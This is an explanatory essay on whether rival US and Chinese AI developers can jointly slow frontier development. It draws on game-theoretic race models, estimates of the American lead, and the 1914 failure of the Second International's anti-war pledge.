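# Can developers in rival states keep shared limits? The record of agreements across national lines

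## What joint restraint between rival developers means

Joint restraint means that two or more rivals each hold back from something they could do, on the understanding that the others will too. Governments have tried it with weapons, and scientists and political parties have tried it across borders, sometimes without waiting for their governments. In 2026 it became a practical question for the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). In late July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading American AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, if that becomes necessary. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

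In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Pacing, as he uses the word, means that companies continue training but take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full stop as both infeasible and undesirable.

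The first objection to a pause concerned China. The campaign group Pause AI includes "If we pause, what about China?" in its list of frequent questions, reproduced in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, and answers that it wants a treaty that China would sign. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* frames the worry in terms of game theory, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. Chinese developers have made no such joint appeal for a slowdown in these terms, either to their own government or to Washington's rivals. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the state-run *Global Times* dismissed Amodei's proposal as a way to curb China's AI.

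 [Correction: strike the clause just above about Chinese developers having made no joint appeal. I have no source for it. The sentence should begin at "The state-run *Global Times*".]

Joint restraint raises three questions: whether developers from rival states can agree on a limit, whether they can keep it once their states are in conflict, and whether they can do either without their governments. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the next, since promises are easy to make while relations are good.

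American developers have mostly answered no to the last question. The July statement is a request to Washington. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that in June the heads of OpenAI called for an international organisation able to slow frontier development. In Amodei's plan, companies in democratic countries coordinate with one another, but governments deal with China, and there is no step in which an American company and a Chinese one make promises to each other. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, another signatory, would rather the laboratories design the mechanisms themselves before the government steps in, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

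### The terms

Two bakeries on one street practise joint restraint if each closes on Sundays because the other does, even though either could open and win the other's customers. *Defection* means doing what the agreement forbids, whether openly or secretly, such as by selling rolls from the back door. A baker who gives notice that he will open on Sundays from next month has withdrawn, not defected, though his neighbour may lose just as much trade.

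*Compliance* is behaviour that matches what an agreement requires, whether or not the agreement caused it. A baker who agrees to close on Sundays complies without effort if he already spends every Sunday at church. This matters for AI because Chinese developers are short of advanced chips. A laboratory that promised not to train a larger model would comply if it lacked the chips to train one, but this would not show whether it would keep the promise once it had them.

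*Verification* is how one party checks that another is complying. If shops agree to close on Sundays, a passer-by can see whether one is open, but catching sales through the back door requires someone to watch it. Pacing is similarly hard to check because nobody can see from outside whether a company took enough time over safety. Amodei's plan therefore starts with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the access of an employee.

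A *developer* is a firm, laboratory or research group that builds a technology, as distinct from the state it works in. A *transnational body* is an organisation whose members are private persons, parties, firms or academies from several states. FIFA, the world football federation, is a transnational body because its members are national football associations, but the United Nations is not, because its members are states.

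### Promises, treaties and tacit restraint

Private bodies can promise one another to hold back. They control their own staff and money, they can let inspectors into their buildings, and they can expel or shame a member that breaks its word. They cannot bind a company that never promised, and a government can order any of them to do the opposite. Rivals who agree to limit what they produce also risk prosecution under competition law in the United States and many other countries. Amodei probably has this in mind when he calls some forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they need government support.

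Governments can conclude a treaty, which binds the states that join it under international law, or issue a declaration, which usually isn't binding. A government can carry out a treaty at home by passing statutes, requiring licences, and punishing violations with fines or prison. It can also fund an inspectorate and admit foreign inspectors to private sites. But no police force can make the governments themselves comply. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions, but the United States and China each hold a veto there and could block any measure against themselves. Punishment therefore has to come from the other parties to the treaty, which can cut trade or stop observing the limit too.

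Under tacit restraint, rivals hold back without discussing it or writing anything down. Two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road may keep their prices high for years this way, because each owner can see the other's sign and will match a cut by the afternoon. Even enemies at war can do this, since they don't have to meet or sign anything. But they have no court, common budget or right to inspect, and their main way to punish a breach is to stop holding back themselves. Both sides must also settle on the same limit without discussing it. That is possible with "none at all" but not with "somewhat slower", so pacing is a poor candidate for tacit restraint.

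### The two industries and the American lead

The main American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. China has large technology companies (Alibaba, Tencent, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok) and younger firms such as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot AI. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts the combined earnings of the six leading Chinese companies at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic take in, and American computing power for AI at roughly sixteen times China's.

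The American lead is the gap between the best American and Chinese models, usually given in months. It limits how far American companies could slow down alone. In a passage that the researcher Zilan Qian quotes, Amodei accepts that if companies in democracies slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. He also hopes that slowing down could provide "an extra year or two" for safety work. Most estimates put the lead well below a year. If they are right, the lead is too short to provide that time, and Chinese developers would have to slow down too.

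Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen, in data up to about December 2025. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's testing centre for AI, placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. The most recent figures are from late November, in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The article cites a September estimate by Mozilla of three to six months for open-weight models. It also includes a projection that the gap may grow to nine months as the United States tightens access to chips and American companies make their models harder to copy.

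Other figures seem much smaller. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford researchers declared the gap "effectively closed" in April, with the best American model 2.7% ahead. Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, puts it at around 3% in October.

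Much of the disagreement over the gap between American and Chinese models comes from the units used to measure it. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about 152 in December 2025 and DeepSeek-V3.2 about 145. The difference is only about 5%, yet the same index shows Chinese models months behind. The Stanford percentage is also based on Arena scores, as Fortune (2026) notes. Those scores come from users who pick the better of two answers, and many everyday questions are too easy to separate the best models.

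The measured gap also depends on the choice of test. In October the ranking company Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index, putting 60% of the weight on private questions or hidden answers and giving more weight to long practical tasks. The gap between the leader and the best open model grew from 3 points to 12, according to ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. The 12-point figure counts a Moonshot model whose weights had not yet been released. The best model that anyone could already download was 26 points behind the leader.

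The American lead may be longer than release dates indicate, since American companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months for this. More importantly, Chinese developers stay close partly by learning from American work, for instance by training on the answers of American models (distillation). The analysis estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. If this is right, a slower American industry would slow the Chinese one too, and the Americans have more room to act alone than a seven-month lead suggests. But the estimate is inferred from the difference in computing power, and nobody has observed Chinese developers working without American models to follow.

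About half a year is a reasonable working estimate of the lead in late 2026. A more accurate estimate might not settle the argument over slowing down, because when Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to do so, none of them had a clear answer.

Most of the Chinese companies also publish their best models as *open-weight* models. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model, alter it and train it further. A developer cannot recall weights once people have copied them, so a limit adopted after publication is too late for that model. Safeguards that depend on the developer watching its users no longer work. Any limit then depends on the restraint of everyone with a large enough computer, rather than a handful of companies. Openness does help with one part of verification, since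 a rival's experts can examine a published model directly, but they still learn nothing about the model now in training.

### What earlier cases can show

Nobody can test joint restraint between AI developers by experiment, and developers have barely begun to attempt it, so the evidence has to come from earlier attempts by other rivals. A single case of two enemies keeping a limit refutes the claim that enemies never do. If the case has good records, historians can also follow the order of events, such as who refused first, what each side knew of the other's work, and when a government stepped in. We can then ask whether the same steps could occur between, say, Anthropic and Moonshot.

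There are too few cases to estimate a success rate. Suppose there were six comparable attempts and two lasted. Even if the six were a random sample, the standard 95% confidence interval for the chance of success would run from about 4% to 78%.

The recorded cases are not a random sample. A broken pledge produces speeches, accusations and memoirs, but rivals who quietly refrain from building something may leave no record. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and historians hear of nine in ten failures but only three in ten successes. Only a quarter of the recorded attempts would then be successes.

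Some limits lasted because the parties had little use for what they gave up, and counting these as successes makes agreements look stronger than they are. Earlier circumstances also differed from those of developers today. A physics laboratory in 1939 had no paying customers to lose by waiting, and its equipment could not be downloaded.

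## When restraint pays both sides, and when rivalry undoes it

An agreement to give up something that neither side wants will last without much help. When both sides still want it, each has to weigh what it would gain by breaking the agreement against what it would lose once the other does the same. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, offers a way to compare the two. A game consists of players, the choices open to them, and a number (the payoff) for how much each player values each combination of choices. A combination is an *equilibrium* if no player can do better by changing only its own choice.

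### The two games

Suppose two states, A and B, each either hold back on a technology or race to build it. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, the payoffs might look like this, with A's payoff first in each cell:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A does better by racing. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would each get if both held back. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because if A promises to hold back and B believes it, B expects 5 from racing instead of 3.

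In an *assurance game*, racing alone is worth less than joint restraint, perhaps because the technology endangers whoever builds it:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here A wants to hold back if B holds back, and to race if B races. Joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria, and the result depends on what each side expects of the other. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to do so. (At 50%, holding back brings 4 or 0 and racing brings 3 or 1, so both average 2.) Promises and inspections can therefore be enough in an assurance game, because they only have to make each side more confident that the other will hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing even if it is certain the other will hold back, so something, such as a penalty, has to change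 the payoffs.

Between states, the penalty is often the end of the agreement. Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma round after round, and both follow a simple rule: hold back until the other side races, then race for good. Write δ for the weight that each side puts on the next round compared with this one. It is low for an impatient government, and also for one that doubts there will be a next round. A defector gains 2 at once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). Restraint pays if

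3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

which works out as δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If δ is simply the chance of another round, the two sides must expect at least two rounds in all. Racing forever is still an equilibrium as well, so patience makes restraint possible without guaranteeing it.

### Rivalry as a number

The analysis so far assumes that neither side cares how the other fares. Rival states usually do, even when they don't hate each other. A government may expect its rival to spend today's gains on missiles later. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models this for AI competition by defining each economy's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's. The *rivalry weight* ψ (psi) is 0 if a side ignores its rival's gains and 1 if it counts them in full as its own losses.

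The same weight can go into the tables above, with each side subtracting ψ times its rival's payoff. Take the prisoner's dilemma at ψ = 0.5. Joint restraint is now worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 to each side, and joint racing 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A lone racer still gets 5, because its rival gets 0 and there is nothing to subtract. Defection now gains 3.5 at once and costs only 1 in each later round. For any ψ, restraint holds if

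δ ≥ (2 + 3ψ)/(4 + ψ).

At ψ = 0.5 the threshold is 0.78, so the two sides must expect at least four and a half rounds instead of two. At ψ = 1 the threshold is 1, and no amount of patience is enough to sustain restraint.

In the assurance game, joint restraint is worth 4 − 4ψ and racing alone is worth 3. Above ψ = 0.25, racing alone is worth more, and joint restraint stops being an equilibrium of the single round. The assurance game has turned into a prisoner's dilemma. Repetition can still rescue restraint (at ψ = 0.5 it takes a δ of 0.4), but confidence alone no longer can. The trouble begins well before 0.25, because rivalry also raises the confidence that each side needs:

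| Rivalry weight ψ | Prisoner's dilemma: lowest δ at which restraint holds | Assurance game: lowest confidence that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 0.62 | 88% |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | none is enough |
| 1 | 1 | none is enough |

A quarrel over trade or territory can therefore end an agreement on AI even if neither government has changed its views on AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, two governments with δ = 0.7 will keep the agreement at ψ = 0.3 and break it at ψ = 0.4.

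The payoffs here are invented, so the exact thresholds mean little, but in any symmetric prisoner's dilemma the patience that restraint requires rises with ψ and reaches 1 at ψ = 1. At ψ = 1, a disaster that hurt both sides equally wouldn't matter to either side, since each would take the other's loss as full compensation for its own. Hardly any government can feel that way about a catastrophe on its own soil, so ψ is probably lower for shared disasters than for trade or arms.

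### How much danger it takes

The same race can be a prisoner's dilemma at one level of danger and an assurance game at another. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, built a game simple enough to show this. Two players take the part of rival companies. In each round, a player chooses Safe development, which moves it one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moves it one and a half steps and pays more at once. The race lasts at least five rounds, nine on average, and whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 units. But a winner who has played Unsafe may suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback grows with the share of Unsafe rounds, up to a maximum p. For players who make the same choice in every round, the expected payoffs to the player on the left are:

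| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always Safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always Unsafe** | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |

When p is near zero there is no dilemma, because two racers get about 68 each and two careful players get only 59. Once p passes 0.13, both players do better if both are careful than if both race, but each still does better by racing against a careful rival, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Above about 0.515, a lone racer gets less than 59, so joint safety becomes stable as well as joint racing, as in an assurance game. Above about 0.921, being careful is the better choice even against a racer, so only joint safety is stable.

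These thresholds rest on two assumptions that fit AI badly. The first is that the setback hits only the winner. If it hit both players, the careful loser's payoff of 5.4 would shrink along with the racer's 68, and racing would remain the best response to racing at any p below 1. The second is that the players cannot react to each other. When Fernández Domingos and Han add players who copy their rival's last move, playing Safe unconditionally is never an equilibrium at the three risk levels they examine. A rival can play Unsafe once, copy from then on, and win by half a step at little risk.

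*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant work. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. In the model, a state that races gains speed, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of the system, which ruins both states. The most important quantity is C, which measures how bad that ruin would be. A safe win is worth 1 and, if the winner takes all, a safe defeat is worth 0.

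If two evenly matched states are in a winner-take-all race with little technological uncertainty, the formulas make racing the only equilibrium when C is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause if the other does and to race if the other races. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. A joint pause is therefore possible only if both governments think the gap between defeat and ruin is larger than the gap between victory and defeat.

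The threshold of 1.6 is sensitive to the assumptions. It drops to 0.8 if the loser keeps 30% of the value of a win, and rises to 2.9 if the chance of losing control is 5% instead of 15%. A state that pauses also gives up fairly little in this model, because it can still win, and when both pause, one of them eventually gets superintelligence safely. A government that accepted an open-ended ban would give up more.

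Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimate of C is rising, citing open letters by researchers, American opinion polls and the AI safety institutes founded since 2023. This evidence does show growing concern, but little of it is about China and none of it gives a value for C, so we can't tell from it which side of the threshold either government is on.

### Leaders, followers and hidden progress

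The United States and China are not evenly matched. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, when one side leads, the side behind is the obstacle to a joint pause. A leader with a nine in ten chance of winning will pause, even alone, once C passes about 1, but the laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 3.7. A leader that slows down for safety gives the laggard an opening.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how a follower that races can help avert disaster. In its model, two firms can each develop AI at any speed from zero to a maximum, while knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed speed, g, below that maximum. There is no danger as long as the more capable system stays within the safe level. Beyond it, a disaster may strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. A firm's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrink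 with its rival's, at a smaller rate β.

Fudenberg and Koh then examine a pattern of behaviour that they call pacing. If the leader is not too far above the safe level, it pauses and the follower races until it has caught up. After that, both advance only as fast as safety does. The follower's sprint does no harm because the danger depends only on the more advanced system. Whether firms will stick to this depends on the *effective hazard*, a single figure for how dangerous a race starting from the safe level would be:

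- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not, since either firm could do better by racing forever.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing at all times is not, because a leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case between them, with a hazard of 0.9 and a leader that is slightly ahead and exactly at the safe level. The leader's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up, even though the danger and the profits are the same either way. If it expects the rival to slow down, it slows down too, and both are safe from then on. If it expects the rival to keep racing, it races, because racing is worth 0.3448 per unit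 of its current profit and slowing down is worth 0.3396, a difference of 1.5%.

Their β resembles the rivalry weight, but it measures how much a rival's progress cuts a firm's profits, and the firm has no wish to see its rival ruined. With a constant hazard, a higher β makes pacing easier to sustain because it reduces the profit firms make when both race. Commercial competition, even when fierce, therefore threatens restraint less than the desire to stay ahead of another country for its own sake.

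Pacing also depends on whether the firms can see each other's progress. If progress stays hidden for a time L, a firm that cheats gains a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of danger, pacing survives only if L is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest using embedded evaluators, the first step of Amodei's plan, to shorten L.

The length of a round has the same effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, since it is the time a defector has before the other side reacts. At ψ = 0.5, a government must give the next round a weight of at least 0.78 to keep an agreement. A government that gives next year a weight of 0.6 will therefore break an agreement under which cheating stays hidden for a year. If cheating is detected after three months, the same government gives the next round a weight of 0.88, the fourth root of 0.6, and the agreement holds. Quick detection can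 offset a good deal of rivalry, but it helps less as ψ approaches 1.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories moving from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. If the laboratories race, they finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen for their joint benefit would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk.

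Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that the laboratories race at the assumed speed. The figures therefore illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. In that mechanism, a laboratory that speeds up improves its chance of winning the commercial prize and bears only a share of the danger it adds. Both incentives to race would vanish if every laboratory published its findings immediately, because none could get ahead and each would feel the full effect of its own research. Openness would then slow the race. Real open-weight releases come late and leave out much of the research, so they would slow it much less.

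To test how people behave in such a race, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people online to play their game, of whom 340 finished, with the maximum risk set at 10%, 60% or 90%. They had registered predictions that people would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, and that a person's taste for risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe about 56% of the time at both 60% and 90% maximum risk, and 64% of the time at 10%.

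The opponent's last move was a much better predictor of a player's choice. If the opponent had just played Unsafe, the odds of an Unsafe reply roughly doubled. The claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to take risks, has weaker support. That pattern appears mainly when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest that those ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. The participants were also strangers playing for a few pounds, and they did not represent countries. Still, the tendency to answer Unsafe with Unsafe is what one would expect in an assurance game, where each player's best choice depends on the other's.

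### Which game describes AI

The argument that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma starts from how quickly a state could lose the race. Catalini and colleagues argue that defeat by a rival with better AI is an immediate risk, while loss of control lies in the future, so governments will cut safety to the minimum. The winner might gain a military and economic advantage that the loser can never reverse. If so, a state that pauses alone has no second round in which to punish the defector, and δ is close to zero. Supporters of this view can also point to what rivals are doing. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which noted that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with over $53 billion in investments shortly after public figures had signed a call to prohibit the technology.

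The formula of Catalini and colleagues adds little to this case because it includes each side's capability but not the harm from lost safety. Each side therefore gains by racing whatever ψ is, even at ψ = 0, so the result does not depend on national rivalry. If ψ is below 1, both sides are better off racing together than pausing together, so they face no dilemma. A prisoner's dilemma arises only if the formula also includes the harm from lost safety, and the size of that harm then determines which game the two sides are playing.

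Others think the danger is large enough to make this an assurance game. Roussel and colleagues cite Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who call the race a "trust dilemma". Racing raises the risk of both a great-power war and a loss of control, so each state is better off holding back if it can trust the other to do the same. Their best point is that a state racing alone is still in danger, because an uncontrolled system built in California would threaten Americans as much as anyone in China. The 5 for racing alone in the prisoner's dilemma table would then be an average of a large gain and a disaster, and it could easily fall below the 3 for mutual restraint. The gain may also be smaller than it looks. Leonard Dung, a co-author of the moratorium paper, and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum have questioned whether the winner of the race would gain a decisive advantage.

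The dispute is mostly about two quantities, the chance that a racer loses control and the value of winning safely. Neither has a reliable estimate, and governments act on what they believe about them. If the danger is as high as the assurance camp thinks, the two states may be in an assurance game and still behave as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and colleagues concede that competitive dynamics still dominate and that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

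The two governments may also be playing different games. Suppose Washington has the payoffs of the assurance game and Beijing those of the prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, Beijing races whatever Washington does, and Washington, knowing this, races too. One government that thinks little of the danger is enough to cause a race, so persuading only one side is not enough. Even if both governments agreed about the danger, they could still race, because a high enough ψ turns an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

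### A state is not one player

The moratorium model treats each state as a single actor with stable preferences. Roussel and colleagues list this among the model's limits and give the example of the United States, where the ruling party also competes with the other party every four years. A president may expect to lose an election by appearing weak towards China, even if restraint would serve the country over twenty years. δ then reflects the time to the next election, and ψ may reflect what voters think of Beijing. A change of government can suddenly alter both numbers, and the other state has to allow for that before it signs an agreement.

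Gan finds that each laboratory has a stronger incentive to race when more laboratories compete, and Roussel and colleagues expect additional states to make a pause harder to achieve. None of these models includes how growing computing power can shorten an agreement's life or the chance that inspectors miss a violation.

The largest omission is the relation between a developer and its state. Fudenberg and Koh write about profit-maximising firms and say only that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. That is a big step, because their pacing equilibrium requires the leader to wait while the follower catches up. An American company might accept this if the alternative were a serious risk of losing everything, but the model does not represent governments, so it cannot show whether Washington would let the company give up a lead over a Chinese one. Gan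 likewise models laboratories under a common rule, without asking who could impose one on laboratories in two rival states.

Suppose that an American and a Chinese developer face the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, care nothing for each other's losses, and have a δ of 0.6. An agreement between them needs a δ of only 0.5, so they can keep one. Now suppose their governments have the same payoffs and the same δ, but a rivalry weight ψ of 0.5. The governments would need a δ of 0.78, and both would rather see the agreement broken. If either government can order its developer to race, the developers' willingness to hold back no longer decides the outcome.

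## Why the socialist parties' pledge against war failed in 1914

The Second International was a federation of socialist parties and trade unions, founded in Paris in 1889. Its members promised one another that they would oppose war between their countries. When war came in August 1914, most members in the warring states supported their own governments within days. Few people expected this. Contemporaries considered the International the most important anti-militarist force in the world, according to *Socialism and the Great War* (Haupt, 1972), and it was a candidate for the Nobel Peace Prize in 1913.

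The Second International held a congress every few years. Between congresses, a bureau in Brussels with two delegates from each country kept the parties in touch. The rules that the 1907 congress approved covered admissions, votes and dues, but set no penalty for a party that ignored a resolution.

The German Social Democratic Party (SPD) was the largest member of the Second International, the federation of socialist parties. By 1914 it had about a million members and 110 of the 397 seats in the Reichstag, the German parliament. The French party had fewer than 100,000 members but about a hundred deputies. Alliances had divided the great powers into two camps, with Germany and France on opposite sides, so a pledge against war was worth little unless both parties kept it.

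### What the parties had promised

Nearly 900 delegates met at Stuttgart in 1907 to decide what socialists should do if war threatened. Jean Jaurès, the leading French socialist, and his colleague Édouard Vaillant proposed opposing war by every means, up to a general strike and an armed uprising. August Bebel, the leader of the German Social Democrats (SPD), called this unacceptable. He argued that on the day war broke out, the German army would call up six million men, about two million of them Social Democrats, and nobody would be left to strike. He proposed instead that each party use whatever means seemed most appropriate.

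The delegates unanimously adopted a version of Bebel's text. In the resolution, reprinted in *Stuttgart Congress, August 18–24, 1907*, they conceded that the International "cannot lay down rigid formulas" for action against militarism. If war threatened, the parties in the countries concerned had to do all they could to prevent it, by the means they thought most effective. If it broke out anyway, they had to work for a quick end and use the crisis to hasten the fall of capitalist rule. The French could read this as including a general strike, and the Germans as excluding one. The only more definite duty was an existing one, which required socialist deputies to refuse money for military and naval armaments.

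Vaillant and Keir Hardie, a British Labour leader, tried again at the Copenhagen congress of 1910. They wanted the International to endorse strikes in the arms industry, mining and transport. A committee rejected the proposal by 119 votes to 58, after the German delegate Georg Ledebour warned that such a resolution would get his party banned. The congress sent it to the bureau for study and put off the debate until the next congress.

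In November 1912, during the First Balkan War, a special congress at Basel adopted a manifesto that repeated the Stuttgart clause and gave each party its own tasks. The text, reprinted in *Basel Congress, November 24–25, 1912*, called on Austrian socialists to prevent an attack on Serbia, and on the German, French and British parties to demand that their governments stay out of any Balkan conflict. The delegates anticipated the crisis of 1914 quite closely, but their manifesto did not specify what a party should do if its government refused. Vaillant assured them that the manifesto did not exclude a strike or an uprising. Dora Montefiore, a British socialist who attended, was less satisfied. In *From a Victorian to a Modern*, she recalls telling the *Daily Herald* that the congress was a "fiasco" because it had not made clear to governments that socialists would go as far as direct action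 against a war.

### From the ultimatum to the war credits

The strike was still undecided when the French party held its own congress in mid-July 1914. Jaurès wanted the International to call a strike while governments were still preparing for war, and to call it off in any country whose government accepted arbitration. Jules Guesde, the leader of the party's Marxist wing, objected that a strike would do the most damage where socialists were best organised, so that country would lose the war. Julius Braunthal notes in *The International and the War* that nobody at the congress discussed the quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, which had begun with the murder of the heir to the Austrian throne at Sarajevo on 28 June.

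On 23 July the leaders of the Austrian party met, and most of them refused even to consider that war was possible. News of Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia came two hours after they finished. The SPD called for mass meetings and demanded that Germany stay out.

On 26 July the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, received Hugo Haase, the SPD's co-chairman, and his colleague Otto Braun. He told them that Germany would stand by Austria. They replied that Germany owed Austria help only in a defensive war, and that a war on Serbia was not one. Joll (1956), in *The Second International 1889-1914*, thinks that Bethmann learned from this meeting, and so in the last days of the crisis worked less to prevent war than to make Russia look like the attacker to the Social Democrats.

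At about the same time, the heads of the French and German trade unions, Léon Jouhaux and Karl Legien, met at a union congress in Brussels. They talked for five minutes, though neither spoke the other's language. Jouhaux apparently offered a French general strike if the Germans would strike too, and Legien gave no answer.

On 28 July, the day Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia, the SPD held twenty-seven meetings against war in Berlin alone. The bureau of the International met in Brussels the next day. Haupt found and published a record of the session, which Joll had believed nobody kept. In it the Czech delegate, Anton Němec, reports that his party and the German-speaking socialists of Austria had considered a general strike but dropped the idea because it would endanger their organisations. Haase criticised the Austrians for their passivity, but he also wanted the next congress to avoid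 disputed subjects, such as a general strike. Jaurès answered that nobody could keep the strike out of the discussion.

The main decision in Brussels was to move the full congress from Vienna on 23 August to Paris on 9 August. The British and Italian delegates voted against the new date, and a British delegate complained that trade unionists would not be able to come. Émile Vandervelde, the Belgian president of the International, remarked that everyone could sleep soundly if the powers took as long to organise a war as socialists took to organise against it. The bureau's closing statement called for more peace meetings and for arbitration between Austria and Serbia. At a rally that evening, Jaurès told thousands of Belgian workers that the French government wanted peace and that French socialists had no need to force a peaceful policy on it.

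On 30 July, the day Russia ordered general mobilisation, Bethmann told the Prussian ministers that, judging by his dealings with the SPD deputy Albert Südekum, they should expect no strike or sabotage. The party's leaders were unsure of their safety, and after a false report of German mobilisation they sent Braun and Friedrich Ebert, Haase's fellow chairman, to Zurich, out of reach of the police.

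Jaurès spent 31 July urging French ministers to restrain Russia. That evening Raoul Villain, a young man who believed nationalist newspapers' claims that Jaurès was a traitor, shot him dead in a Paris café.

Germany declared war on Russia on 1 August. The SPD had meanwhile sent Hermann Müller, a member of its executive, to find out what the French socialists would do. On 2 August, Vaillant told a mass meeting in Paris that his party would support the government only if France were attacked. Germany declared war on France on 3 August, and Müller came home the same day. According to *The Second International* (Ugur Cinar and Cinar, 2014), he told the SPD deputies to expect a French vote for war credits, the loans that fund a war. This was a setback for the deputies who wanted to refuse the German credits, among them Haase, Ledebour and Karl Liebknecht.

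The SPD deputies decided that day to vote for the credits. Accounts differ on the size of the minority, but the usual count is 78 votes to 14. Party discipline bound the opponents, so the party voted for the credits as a bloc on 4 August. Haase himself announced the decision and justified it as support for a defensive war. The French socialists voted for their own government's credits the same day, and the Paris congress never met.

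Vandervelde joined the Belgian government after the German invasion. The Austrian party could not vote in parliament because the government had suspended it. In Britain, Hardie and the Labour politician Arthur Henderson had called for large public meetings against war, and one filled Trafalgar Square on 2 August. Within days most Labour members of parliament supported the war, though Hardie did not. Gustave Hervé had demanded at Stuttgart that workers answer any war with an uprising, whoever had started it. He became a French patriot and renamed his newspaper *Victory*.

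*1914—The Collapse of the Second International* lists two exceptions among the socialist parties of the warring countries, those of Russia and Serbia. In Russia the deputies of both main socialist factions, the Bolsheviks and the Mensheviks, refused to vote for war credits and walked out of parliament. Within months the police had arrested the Bolshevik deputies. Both deputies of Serbia's small socialist party voted against the credits, although Austria-Hungary had attacked their country.

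### Betrayal and helplessness

Lenin, the leader of the Bolsheviks, argued that the men who ran the International had long ago exchanged revolution for reform, and that in August 1914 they betrayed socialism openly. This became the official view of the Communist International, which his followers founded in 1919. The best textual evidence for it is the rule against granting money for armaments, which the deputies broke on 4 August on any plain reading. Bethmann's confidence on 30 July also suggests that at least one SPD deputy had given him assurances.

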